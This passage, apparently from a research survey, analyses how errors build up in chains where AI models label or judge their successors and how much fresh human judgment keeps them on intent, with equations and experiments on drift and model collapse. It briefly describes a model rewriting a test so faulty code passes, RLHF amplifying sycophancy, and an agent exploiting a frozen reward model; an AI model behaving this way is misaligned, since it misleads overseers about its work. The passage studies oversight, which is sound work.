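# How much fresh human judgment chains of AI oversight need to stay on intent

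## Chains of AI oversight and the human share in them

An oversight chain is a sequence of AI models in which each one helps to train, label or check the next. Developers build such chains because modern models produce too much for people to judge, and some of it is too difficult for them. Models take over part of the judging, and people supply a shrinking share. If the models' judgments differ a little from what people would have decided, each successor can learn the difference and add its own. No study has measured how much new human judgment a full chain of frontier models, the most capable of their time, needs to prevent this, so the evidence comes from mathematics, small experiments and single steps of larger chains.

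### A chain with numbers

The usual starting point is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several model-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores answers by predicting human preferences. Finally, the fine-tuned GPT-3 answered 31,000 prompts without human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model to raise its scores.

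If a reward model gives two answers to the same prompt scores of r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The reward model thus uses comparisons that people made to predict their preferences between answers that no person has looked at.

The chain gains a link when the finished assistant labels data for the next model. Suppose the procedure above produced assistant A, and its developer now wants a successor, B. People compare some pairs of B's answers, A compares many more, and a new reward model learns from both sets of comparisons. Later, B compares pairs of C's answers in the same way. The numbers in this table are invented.

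| Step | Comparisons by people | Comparisons by the previous assistant | Scores from the reward model | Human share of comparisons | Human share of all judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training A | 40,000 | 0 | 960,000 | 100% | 4% |
| Link from A to B | 10,000 | 190,000 | 1,800,000 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Link from B to C | 2,000 | 398,000 | 3,600,000 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

The human share, h, is the fraction of the judgments used at a link that come fresh from people. As the last two columns show, its size depends heavily on what is counted. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained game-playing and simulated robot agents with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), on a language model from the chip maker NVIDIA, reports about 20,000 human-annotated items, with software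 generating over 98% of the data for fine-tuning. These percentages aren't comparable, because the first is a share of everything the agents did and the second is a share of training data. Counting comparisons is usually more informative than counting scores, since the scores only extend the comparisons to new answers.

Training B's reward model on A's verdicts is a form of distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another model or of a slower procedure. The textbook chapter *Iterated Amplification* calls the two models teacher and student, and notes that the student often learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as its final answers. The student cannot distinguish the teacher's mistakes from its correct verdicts, so it learns both.

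Researchers call the wider problem scalable oversight, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents two definitions of it. The older one is the problem of using a limited amount of human oversight effectively. The other, from Bowman, Hyun and colleagues' *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. A chain usually faces both problems. Spending more on labelling eases the shortage of labels but does little to help a labeller who cannot follow the work.

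### Where people sit in the main schemes

*Comprehension Audits* also finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. The simpler practice in the table, in which a model labels answers in place of a person, is common. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), current training often relies on human or AI feedback, and developers often collect the human labels in advance. The more elaborate schemes differ mainly in what people do in them.

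*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The developer then trains the model to produce the combined answer directly. To save human time, the developer also trains a second model to imitate the person's splitting and combining, and has to keep updating it as the first model changes.

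In recursive reward modelling, a person remains the evaluator. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes using each trained agent to help the user evaluate the next one, for example by summarising a novel that the user has no time to read. Leike and colleagues expect the user's share of the evaluation to shrink as the chain lengthens.

In debate, two models argue for competing answers, and a person judges which of them gave the most true and useful information. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, accepted that people could not judge every debate during training. They suggested that a reward model judge most debates and that people judge some of the same ones to measure how well their judgments agree with the model's.

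In weak-to-strong training, no person takes part in the link between the supervising model and the model it trains. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had a small model label data for a much larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a model smarter than they are. They used ground truth (labels that an experiment treats as correct) to train the small model and to measure how well the large one did.

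In successor training, a model helps produce the next version of itself. Anthropic described this in 2026 when it published a new constitution for its Claude models, a document on how they should behave and why. Claude writes training conversations and ranks possible answers based on the constitution, and Anthropic can use the results to train future versions. People write the constitution and evaluate the outcome. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that frontier developers increasingly use their most capable models to help develop and align future ones.

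### Four meanings of "how much"

A developer who asks how much human judgment these schemes need could mean the share of labels that come from people, the number of those labels, the interval between human checks, or which cases people judge. The answers to these questions can conflict.

The human share of judgments matters most for training. At the link from B to C in the table, 2,000 comparisons come from people and 398,000 from a machine, so the human ones have little influence on the reward model if training weights all comparisons equally. For measuring how often B is wrong, the number of human judgments matters more than their share. If people judged a random sample of 2,000 pairs and found B's verdict wrong in about 5% of them, B's true error rate would probably be within one percentage point of that, whether B had labelled 400,000 pairs or 40 million.

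The absolute number of human judgments also determines how much work people must do. In the theoretical scheme of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the debating models predict human answers for themselves, so people only have to answer the questions put to them in training by the verifier, the procedure that decides the debate. Experiments can use a small number of judgments. In the 2017 work, Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari video game. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues found that comparisons from the same ranking were so strongly correlated that a reward model overfitted when all the comparisons were shuffled together as if they were separate. Thirty-six comparisons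 by one person on one prompt therefore carry much less information than 36 comparisons by different people on different prompts.

The interval between checks can change while the total stays fixed. *ALMA* (2024) reports aligning a language model with about 9,000 human-labelled items instead of the usual millions. After an initial stage on 5,000 seed examples, the model trained for ten rounds on data it had generated itself. In the 2017 experiments, by contrast, labels kept arriving at a falling rate. After twice as many training steps, people answered about half as many queries per unit of time, so each doubling of the training time brought roughly the same number of new labels. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes an overseer who inspects the model whenever it changes, rather than at set times. That overseer is a person working with the model's help,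 but the paper allows that an actual person need not always take part in the amplification step, so frequent checks are not necessarily frequent human checks.

A reward model may learn nothing from 2,000 human judgments on easy pairs, because it could already predict them. To avoid this, Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many pairs of video clips as they meant to use and showed people the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most. The idea is sensible, but on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

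### Fresh, stored and written judgment

A human judgment is fresh if a person makes it on the current model's cases. Much of what developers call human feedback consists of stored labels that people gave to an earlier model's outputs. For example, NVIDIA trained a reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on existing collections of human preferences plus synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) then reused that training set, with a language model judging the answers. The people who gave those preferences had never seen an answer from Nemotron-Cascade 2. InstructGPT had a milder version of this problem, since most of its comparisons were of answers from models at the imitation stage, before reinforcement learning had changed their behaviour.

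Reusing stored labels takes little human effort, and they may be good enough for cases that resemble the old ones. They become less reliable when training leads the model to behave in ways they don't cover. In one of the 2017 tests, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the beginning. On the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, because the early labels captured only part of the aim and no later labels supplied the rest. The agent played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

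Written principles are also human judgments, but they are general ones that people make before the cases arise. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits Constitutional AI, a method in which a model gives feedback according to such principles, with showing that they can partly replace continuous human judgment. A person or a model still has to decide what a principle implies for a particular answer, and when a model decides, the result is a machine judgment, however carefully people worded the principle. Burns and colleagues point out that Constitutional AI still used an initial phase of RLHF, so it did not rely on principles alone. Anthropic also warns readers of Claude's constitution about a gap between intention and reality.

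Some labels mix the categories. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people supplied "gold" labels, and language models produced "silver" ones using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. A silver label draws on human judgment and may well be accurate, but it does not count towards h because no person has considered the case.

People may also use AI to produce the labels they submit. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that some contractors had lost their jobs for using AI to do the rating and writing that OpenAI wanted from people. Such projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. The report does not establish how common the practice is, but a developer who computes h from payment records will get an upper limit on its true value.

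### Intent, drift and lack of skill

In these comparisons, intent means what the people in charge want the system to do, as they would judge it with adequate information. The definition requires adequate information because people approve things they have not understood. For example, someone who accepts a program without noticing that it deletes the backups did not intend the deletion. Whose intent should count is a separate question, which Leike and colleagues set aside when they defined alignment as behaviour in accordance with the user's intentions.

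Human labels are noisy measurements of intent. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, and acknowledged that the inference could be wrong. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Even a chain with h at 100% could therefore depart from intent.

Drift is the difference between a model's behaviour or judgments and intent, tracked from one link in the chain to the next. Suppose a developer wants concise answers, but assistant A slightly favours long ones. B learns from A's labels and favours them a little more, and C, the next in the chain, pads every reply. Comparing C with B might reveal almost nothing, because they share most of the fault, so the developer has to compare C with what people want. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "alignment drift" differently,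 to mean the gradual change of a single agent that keeps learning from its experiences, with no detectable anomaly at any one step.

A model may give a wrong answer because it lacks skill, not because it has drifted. Suppose a model is asked to repair a program that fails a test. It lacks the skill if it tries and cannot find the fault, but if it rewrites the test so that the faulty program passes, it has enough skill and is pursuing the wrong aim. Bowman and colleagues offer a practical way to distinguish the two. They count a model as capable of a task if a modest intervention, such as fine-tuning on a moderate amount of good data, makes it perform well. A model that is capable in this sense but still performs badly when simply asked is what they call misaligned. The criterion is rough, since fine-tuning can also teach some skill.

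A model's skill and its adherence to human intent can change independently. In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model was better at following instructions. The opposite happened in an Atari experiment that Leike and colleagues reproduce. Researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent against it, and the agent earned steadily more predicted reward while its actual game score collapsed. Rising benchmark results along a chain are thus weak evidence that its models remain on intent.

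The two faults combine at the links in the chain. If assistant A cannot follow B's code, it will approve some bad programs, and B, learning from those approvals, may start to aim for programs that look right to A. Burns and colleagues recognised the same danger in their design, where a strong model could learn to imitate its weak supervisor, including its errors. Leike and colleagues left open whether such mistakes grow from one agent to the next or training can dampen them. Fresh human labels at each link are one way to limit these mistakes.

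## How error builds up in a chain and how fresh human labels limit it

The error in a chain levels off or keeps growing, depending on how much each link adds and how much the fresh human labels remove.

### The simplest loop

Let e(t) be the error after link t, in percentage points. It might be the extra share of faulty programs that a model approves and well-informed people would reject. People supply a share h of the labels and, for now, make no mistakes. The previous model supplies the rest, complete with its error. Training rarely reproduces the labels exactly, so it adds a per-link error δ:

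e(t) = (1 − h) · e(t − 1) + δ

Each link removes h times the inherited error and adds δ. The two amounts are equal when the error is δ/h, so that is where it settles. If δ is 1 point and h is 10%, the limit is 10 points. If h is zero, nothing removes the old error, and it grows by a point per link for as long as the chain continues. With δ at 1 point and a starting error of zero, the equation gives these errors in points:

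| Human share at each link | After 5 links | After 20 links | After 50 links | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 4.1 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 4.9 | 18.2 | 39.5 | 100 |
| 0% | 5.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 | none |

After five links, a chain with 1% human labels has only 0.1 points less error than a chain with none, so a short experiment can't show whether a small human share is enough for a long chain. The invented chain from A to C, with human shares of 100%, 5% and 0.5%, has the same problem. Its errors are 1 point at A, 1.95 at B and 2.94 at C. With no human labels after A, the error at C would be 3 points, so the 12,000 human comparisons at B and C reduce it by only 0.06.

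All the growth in error comes from δ. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses a language model that trains repeatedly on a mixture of real text and its own output, in the ideal case where training reproduces the mixture perfectly. With 10% real text, each round multiplies the inherited error by 0.9. With no real text, the model doesn't change, so training on its own output preserves old error without adding any.

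In this ideal case, the share of real text can shrink towards zero and still eventually remove all the inherited error, as long as the sum of the shares grows without limit. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, while shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on don't, and leave half the error permanently. A developer can't rely on this, because real training adds some error each time. If every link adds the same δ and the human share falls to zero, the error in the loop grows without limit.

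Keeping old data slows the correction. If the developer discards each round's data, a 10% share of fresh data halves the inherited error in about seven rounds. Hardt shows that if the developer keeps all the data and adds more with the same fresh share each round, the error shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds raised to the power −0.1. Each halving then takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as the one before.

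### Taori and Hashimoto's bound

Taori and Hashimoto proved in *Data Feedback Loops* (2023) that the limit δ/h holds under conditions that they could partly test. Their setup represents an internet that fills up with model output. A developer trains a first model on human-labelled examples. In each later round, people label m new examples, the latest model labels k more, and the developer trains a new model on all the old and new examples. The human share of the new labels is m/(m + k). They track a bias statistic, a single number that summarises the model's outputs, such as the percentage of images it labels "dog".

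Their main condition is "uniform faithfulness". A training method is uniformly faithful with error δ if, whatever labels the training data contain, the model's statistic differs from the data's by at most δ on average. If δ also doesn't rise as the dataset grows, then with m human and k model labels per round, the model's statistic stays on average within δ(m + k)/m of the human value, however many rounds follow. With 1,000 human and 4,000 model labels per round, this limit is 5δ, which is again δ/h, with h = 20%.

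The proof tracks the gap d between the dataset's average and the human value. The latest model's labels have a gap of at most d + δ, since the model adds at most δ to what it learned, and new human labels have a gap of zero. Each model label therefore raises the total gap by at most δ relative to the existing average, and each human label lowers it by d. With k model labels and m human labels, these effects balance when m × d = k × δ, so the gap of a dataset that starts at zero can never exceed kδ/m. The newest model may add up to δ more, so its gap is at most δ(m + k)/m.

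The size of δ depends partly on how the model chooses its labels. Taori and Hashimoto illustrate this with photographs of female healthcare workers, two-thirds of them nurses and one-third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A classifier that picks the likeliest label labels every new photograph "nurse". If the developer adds as many of these as there were originals, the share of "nurse" labels in the data rises from 67% to 83%. A model that instead picks "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time leaves the share at 67%.

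Sampling is less accurate on individual cases. The first classifier labels 67% of the photographs correctly, and the sampler only 56%. The theorem limits drift in the overall proportion, and a model can keep that proportion right while getting many individual cases wrong. In an oversight chain, the same choice comes up when people disagree. If 60% of people prefer the shorter of two answers and a judge model always votes for the shorter one, its successor learns from a unanimous vote. The judge can avoid this by passing on the 60% as a probability.

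Taori and Hashimoto ran the procedure on three tasks:

- **Sorting small images, half of them dogs.** The dataset started at 50,000 images and grew by 5,000 in each of 90 rounds. The share that the model called dogs rose by 0.8 points when the model labelled 80% of the new images, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. Both results were within the bound. Accuracy improved over the same rounds, by 1.6 and 2.4 points, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the drift.
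- **Describing the activity and the people in photographs.** For a group of activities in which 70% of the labels were female, the first model already answered "female" 90% of the time. With δ at 20 points, the bound allows a drift of 100 points at h = 20% and 40 points at h = 50%, so it rules out nothing. After 16 rounds the model answered "female" 97% and 95% of the time. In activities with a male majority, the predictions became more male, and an average over all the activities could have hidden both changes.
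- **Completing sentences with GPT-2, a small language model.** People wrote 20% of the new completions. Human text contained 0.1 quotation marks per completion on average. When the model sampled its words, its average rose from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search, which looks for the likeliest completion, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7.

The beam-search result exceeded the bound for that number of rounds. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because beam search doesn't meet the faithfulness condition, but it shows what can happen when a developer applies the formula without checking that condition. Under beam search, the model moved further from the human data it was supposed to match. In that data, 23% of completions were toxic, but the model's share fell from 14.5% to 11.5%, a change that looks harmless.

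These experiments tested labelling and text completion, not models that judge other models. They support the general form of the loop and show that δ can differ greatly between tasks with the same human share.

### When a link magnifies error

In the simple loop, a successor inherits error at its original size. Training can also magnify error, as when the nurse classifier turned a two-thirds majority into a unanimous one. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed reward models that learn from people who slightly favour answers that agree with them. In the standard formulation, training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

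Suppose 30% of a model's answers agree with a user's false belief, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer one point above every answer that corrects the user. Training raises the share of agreeing answers to 54% at an optimisation strength of 1 and to 76% at a strength of 2. If only 1% of the answers had agreed at the start, a strength of 1 would have raised the share to less than 3%, so a model that already gives the correct answer with high probability is much less exposed. Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tested.

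The gain, g, is the factor by which a link multiplies inherited error:

e(t) = (1 − h) · g · e(t − 1) + δ

The error settles only if (1 − h) · g is below 1, which means that h must exceed 1 − 1/g. A gain of 1.25 therefore needs more than 20% human labels. At exactly 20%, the labels only cancel the magnification, and the error still grows by δ per link. Just above the threshold, the error settles but can still be large. With δ at 1 point, it settles at 80 points when h is 21% and at 8 points when h is 30%. If g is below 1, the error settles even with no human labels. With g at 0.8 and δ still at 1 point, it settles at 5 points. Leike and colleagues leave open whether training can dampen mistakes from one agent to the next, which here means whether g is below 1.

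This is an illustrative extension of the simple loop, and the gain of a link between frontier models is unknown. Similar thresholds appear in the theory of performative prediction, which concerns models whose predictions change the data that later versions learn from. *Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that repeated retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to the model. It also gives an example that never settles, in which the outcome is always 0 after the model predicts 1 and always 1 after it predicts 0, so each retraining reverses the prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the condition for settling as ε < γ/β, where ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, γ is the minimum curvature of the training loss, and β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change. Beyond that point, the theorem no longer guarantees that retraining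 settles, but it doesn't prove that the error will grow.

Adding human labels is one remedy for a high gain, and penalizing large predictions is another. Hardt shows that a strong enough penalty makes retraining converge even when the model influences its data much more than the true signal does. The resulting model ranks cases correctly but gets their absolute values wrong. That might be good enough for a judge model that only chooses the better of two answers, but it would be risky for one that decides whether an answer is safe enough to release.

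### When people are wrong too

The loop so far contains perfect human labels. Suppose instead that they miss intent by a constant amount b, perhaps because labellers prefer confident answers. Fresh labels then pull the model towards b and not towards zero:

e(t) = (1 − h) · e(t − 1) + h · b + δ

The limit becomes b + δ/h. If the human bias b is 3 points, δ is 1 point and h is 10%, the error settles at 13 points. More human labels reduce only δ/h, so even at h = 100% the error is 4 points. When the gain g is above 1, human bias raises the limit by more, because the links magnify it along with the other errors. At g = 1.25 and h = 30%, a human bias of 3 points raises the limit from 8 points to about 15. This too is an illustrative extension, and it assumes that all the errors point the same way, since opposite errors would partly cancel.

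Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a model that generates data, has a person or another model accept or reject each item, and retrains on what remains. For linear regression, they proved that under suitable versions of this process the model converges to the centre of the verifier's beliefs, even if that differs from the truth. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change where the model ends up. If the verifier is only slightly biased, the first rounds can improve the model because filtering removes random error, but later rounds can stop helping or undo the gains. A developer who tested only the first few links of such a chain might therefore see only the improvement.

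### How long a chain can go between checks

A developer can also concentrate human labels at a few links instead of spreading them evenly. Suppose people can supply 10% of the labels across ten links, with δ at 1 point and no magnification (a gain of 1). An even spread leads to a steady error of 10 points. If people instead supply every label at one link in ten, the error climbs from 1 point to 10 and then drops back to 1, averaging 5.5. At a gain of 1.25, the error grows without limit under the even spread but stays between 1 and about 33 points when the labels are concentrated.

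That result follows from the equation, but it might not hold in real training. It requires that people can judge every kind of case at the link they label. It also requires that the successor lose its inherited error along with the old labels, which is doubtful if it starts from its predecessor's weights.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, approach the interval through reliability. They divide a long task into units, each of which is correct with a probability of at least p if all the earlier ones were. The probability that L units in a row are all correct is then at least p multiplied by itself L times, or p^L. If a developer wants that figure to be at least τ when the next check arrives, the longest gap is

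L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With p at 0.95 and τ at 0.5, the gap is 13 units. It rises to 68 if p is 0.99, and falls to 2 if p stays at 0.95 and τ rises to 0.9. The figure of 13 is an illustration and not a recommendation, since it accepts a guarantee of only about even odds that everything is still correct when the check comes.

The units are steps in an agent's work, such as one cycle of editing and testing a program. The formula applies to an oversight chain only by analogy, with p as the probability that a link preserves intent. It also treats error as all or nothing, while drift in the loop grows gradually.

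Checks can fail as well. If each check repairs a faulty state with probability of at least q and leaves correct states alone, the risk that at least one of k checks ends in a faulty state is at most

1 − [p^L + (1 − p^L) · q]^k

For 100 units with p at 0.95, q at 0.99 and a check at least every 13 units, there are eight checks and the bound is 3.83%. If q falls to 0.8, the bound rises to about 56%, and if q is zero, the checks have no effect. A 99% repair rate is demanding for a person reviewing 13 units of unfamiliar work.

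A single check at the end has a bound of only 0.994%, but Li and colleagues warn that the two bounds cannot be used to rank the schedules. The 3.83% includes failures at intermediate checks that later work might repair. The comparison also assumes the same 99% repair rate for the final check, although the guaranteed chance that 100 units in a row are correct is only about 0.6%. Finding and repairing all the consequences of an early mistake would probably be much harder by then.

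### Where the assumptions fail

Taori and Hashimoto kept the inputs the same and let only the labels change, but in an oversight chain, a new model also produces new kinds of answers to judge. The classic analysis of this problem comes from robotics and games, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). It considers a model that learns to copy an expert, for instance at steering a car. The model may err only rarely in situations the expert gets into, but one error can take it somewhere the expert never went, where it has no training. Over T steps, an error rate of ε can therefore lead to as many as T²ε mistakes instead of Tε. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is up to 10 mistakes instead of 0.1.

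In DAgger, their remedy, the learner acts and the expert says what to do in the situations the learner reaches. The developer adds these answers to the data and retrains the learner. If the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes, the total error grows only in proportion to T. If a single mistake can't be repaired, the guarantee may be no better than before. DAgger addresses errors within one run, not across generations of models, but it strengthens the case for fresh human judgments over stored ones.

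Assuming that δ is constant and always points the same way is pessimistic. If errors are independent and random in direction, with a typical size of 1 point, the typical total at h = 10% settles near 2.3 points instead of 10. With no human labels, it keeps growing, but reaches only about 10 points instead of 100 after 100 links. The per-link error can also shrink as data accumulate. When Taori and Hashimoto held the training set for the dog images at its original size, the drift was larger and came closer to their bound. The limit δ/h is therefore most useful for systematic errors, such as a preference for long answers that every link strengthens.

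An average human share can hide cases that people never judge. If people supply 10% of all labels but only for programs short enough to read, then h is zero for long programs, and the error there grows by δ at every link. Similarly, in a version of the theory where the model's influence differs between inputs, Hardt finds that each input converges or diverges at its own rate. The threshold therefore applies to each kind of case separately, unless the model carries over what it learns from one kind to another.

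Finally, a correction helps only if the model learns it. If training captures only half the effect of each human label, a 10% share works like 5%, and the limit doubles from 10 points to 20. A developer can also give human labels more weight. At the link from B to C, where people made 0.5% of the comparisons, counting each of theirs 20 times would give them about 9% of the total weight. But the reward model would also learn the random mistakes in those 2,000 comparisons more thoroughly, which could raise δ.

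### Why no single percentage is enough

The share that a chain needs depends on how much error its developer can accept and on three quantities that vary between chains. Combining the gain and the human bias in one equation gives the share needed to keep the long-run error within 5 points:

| Per-link error, δ | Gain, g | Human bias, b | Human share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.8 | 0 | 0% |
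| 0.1 points | 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 1 point | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 1 point | 1.25 | 0 | 36% |
| 1 point | 1 | 3 points | 50% |
| 1 point | 1.25 | 3 points | 69% |
| 1 point | 1 | 5 points | impossible |

None of these values is extreme, yet the number of human labels needed ranges from zero to more than people could supply. A high share of human data is also not enough by itself. In one variant of the GPT-2 experiment, people wrote 95% of the new completions, and beam search still made the repetition much worse. The fault was in how the model chose its words, so extra human text did little to correct it.

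A developer would have to estimate δ, g and b for each important kind of case, and re-estimate them whenever the training method or the model changed. A share of fresh human labels that limited the error at one link might be too small at the next.

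## Experiments on training with a shrinking share of human data

Researchers have measured the effect of fresh human input most closely in generative models, which learn to produce text or images like those in their training data. When each model trains on the previous one's output, the experimenter knows how much human data each round contains and can test every model on human data that none of them has seen. These chains pass on data rather than judgments, so they are only an analogy for oversight.

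### Chains with no new human data

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (2007), Griffiths and Kalish analysed a chain of learners who each learn a language from sentences that the previous learner produced. All the learners share a prior, which is the probability they give each possible language before hearing any sentences. Each learner updates these probabilities on the sentences it hears, then picks a language at random in proportion to the updated probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, over many learners, the chance that a learner speaks a given language approaches that language's prior probability, whatever language the first speaker used.

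Suppose the first speaker uses one of two word forms 90% of the time. Each learner hears ten examples and starts out treating every rate of use as equally likely. On average, each link then moves the rate a sixth of the remaining way to 50%, so the expected rate is 66% after five links and 56% after ten. With 100 examples per learner, the expected rate still moves toward 50%, but more slowly, and is 83% after ten links.

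The proof assumes that learners hear only their predecessor, that they know how speakers produce sentences, and that the chain can eventually get from any language to any other. If learners always pick the most probable language, the outcome also depends on how much data each one receives. Neural networks don't meet these conditions exactly, but the result suggests that a chain without new human input can end up reflecting its learners' built-in tendencies more than the human data it started with.

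A learner that has no prior and copies the frequencies in its data does no better. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* that a simple language model of this kind, retrained only on its own output, always ends up producing a single token (a word or piece of a word) in a given context. The chance of ending on a particular token equals that token's share of the original data. If people write "toward" 70% of the time and "towards" 30%, then 70% of chains of retrained models will end up writing only "toward". The average over many chains would still be 70%, even though each chain had lost one of the two words.

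Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the number of rounds before a word vanishes is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text, so rare words usually disappear first.

### Keeping a tenth of the original text

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) gave this process its usual name, model collapse. A collapsing model first loses rare cases. Later, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

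They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They then had the model generate a continuation of every 64-token passage and trained the next model on those continuations. They measured perplexity on the original text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real text reduced it from 115 to 34.

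For training with no original text in later rounds, the paper gives the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This probably means that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, since a rise from 20 to 28 wouldn't fit a starting value of 34. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

In another condition, each round included a random 10% of the original text, and performance fell only slightly. The comparison with models that got no original text is confounded, because those models trained for five epochs (passes through the data) and the models with 10% trained for ten. The 10% was also stored text that people had written before the chain began, so the experiment doesn't test fresh input.

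### Accumulating data

Most of these early experiments discarded each round's data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with keeping all of it. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data came from models. In each round, the latest model generated a new collection of the same size, and a newly initialised model was trained on it, with or without the earlier collections.

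The table gives the loss on held-out stories for a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters. A rise of 0.69 doubles the perplexity.

| Training data in each round | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest stories only | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Newest stories only, in a collection that grows each round | 1.82 | 2.18 | not reported |
| Newest stories only, with likelier words strongly favoured | 1.82 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
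| All stories so far | 1.82 | 1.74 | not reported |

Replacing the data raised perplexity from about 6 to 18 by round 10. Models trained on accumulated data did slightly better in round 4 than in round 1, although the original stories made up only a quarter of their data by then. Their datasets had also grown, but that can't be the whole explanation, because loss still got worse when a growing dataset came only from the newest model.

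How the models chose words mattered more than the size of the collection. Replacement did far more damage when the models strongly favoured likelier words, an effect similar to that of beam search in Taori and Hashimoto's experiment. Accumulation still worked under the same setting, with a loss of 1.75 in round 4.

Accumulating data worked less well for pictures of faces. The error still rose slowly, and glasses and accessories seemed to disappear from the generated faces.

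Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression. Let c be the expected error of the first model. If each round replaces the data, the error after n rounds is c × n. If the data accumulate, it is

c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds 1.64c. The random error from round i affects only one part in i of the accumulated data, and squaring that fraction gives 1/i². After 100 rounds, the error is 100c with replacement and about 1.63c with accumulation. A collection that grows but contains only the newest model's output falls in between, at 5.2c.

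This result depends on the errors being random. If every model instead adds the same systematic error δ to its labels, such as a slight preference for long answers, the same formula gives an error of δ × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n). That is 1.9δ after ten rounds and 4.2δ after 100, and it grows without limit. This calculation extends the regression model and is not one of the paper's results. It suggests that keeping the original data greatly slows systematic drift but doesn't stop it, because the human share keeps shrinking.

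### New human data in every round

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, compared stored and fresh data in image generators. Quality or variety fell noticeably within five generations when training used no real images after the first round. Keeping the original photographs of faces slowed the decline, but they concluded that fixed data only delays it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the same curves showed the error levelling off.

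Fresh data had a clearer effect. When a model that generates handwritten digits was trained on 2,000 new real images and 2,000 synthetic ones in each round, its error settled at a level that didn't depend on how good the first model had been. A simpler statistical model settled in the same way with 100 new real items and 900 synthetic ones. A poor first model therefore did no lasting harm, which is encouraging for oversight chains whose first judge is flawed.

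Synthetic data helped up to a certain amount, because it carried information from real data in earlier rounds. More than that did harm, and the limit was lower when the generator favoured typical images over varied ones.

### Conditions on the real share

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, derived a condition for fine-tuning a model repeatedly on a fixed real dataset plus its own latest output. Let λ be the ratio of synthetic to real data. A model that starts close enough to the best one available returns to it if

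λ × (1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

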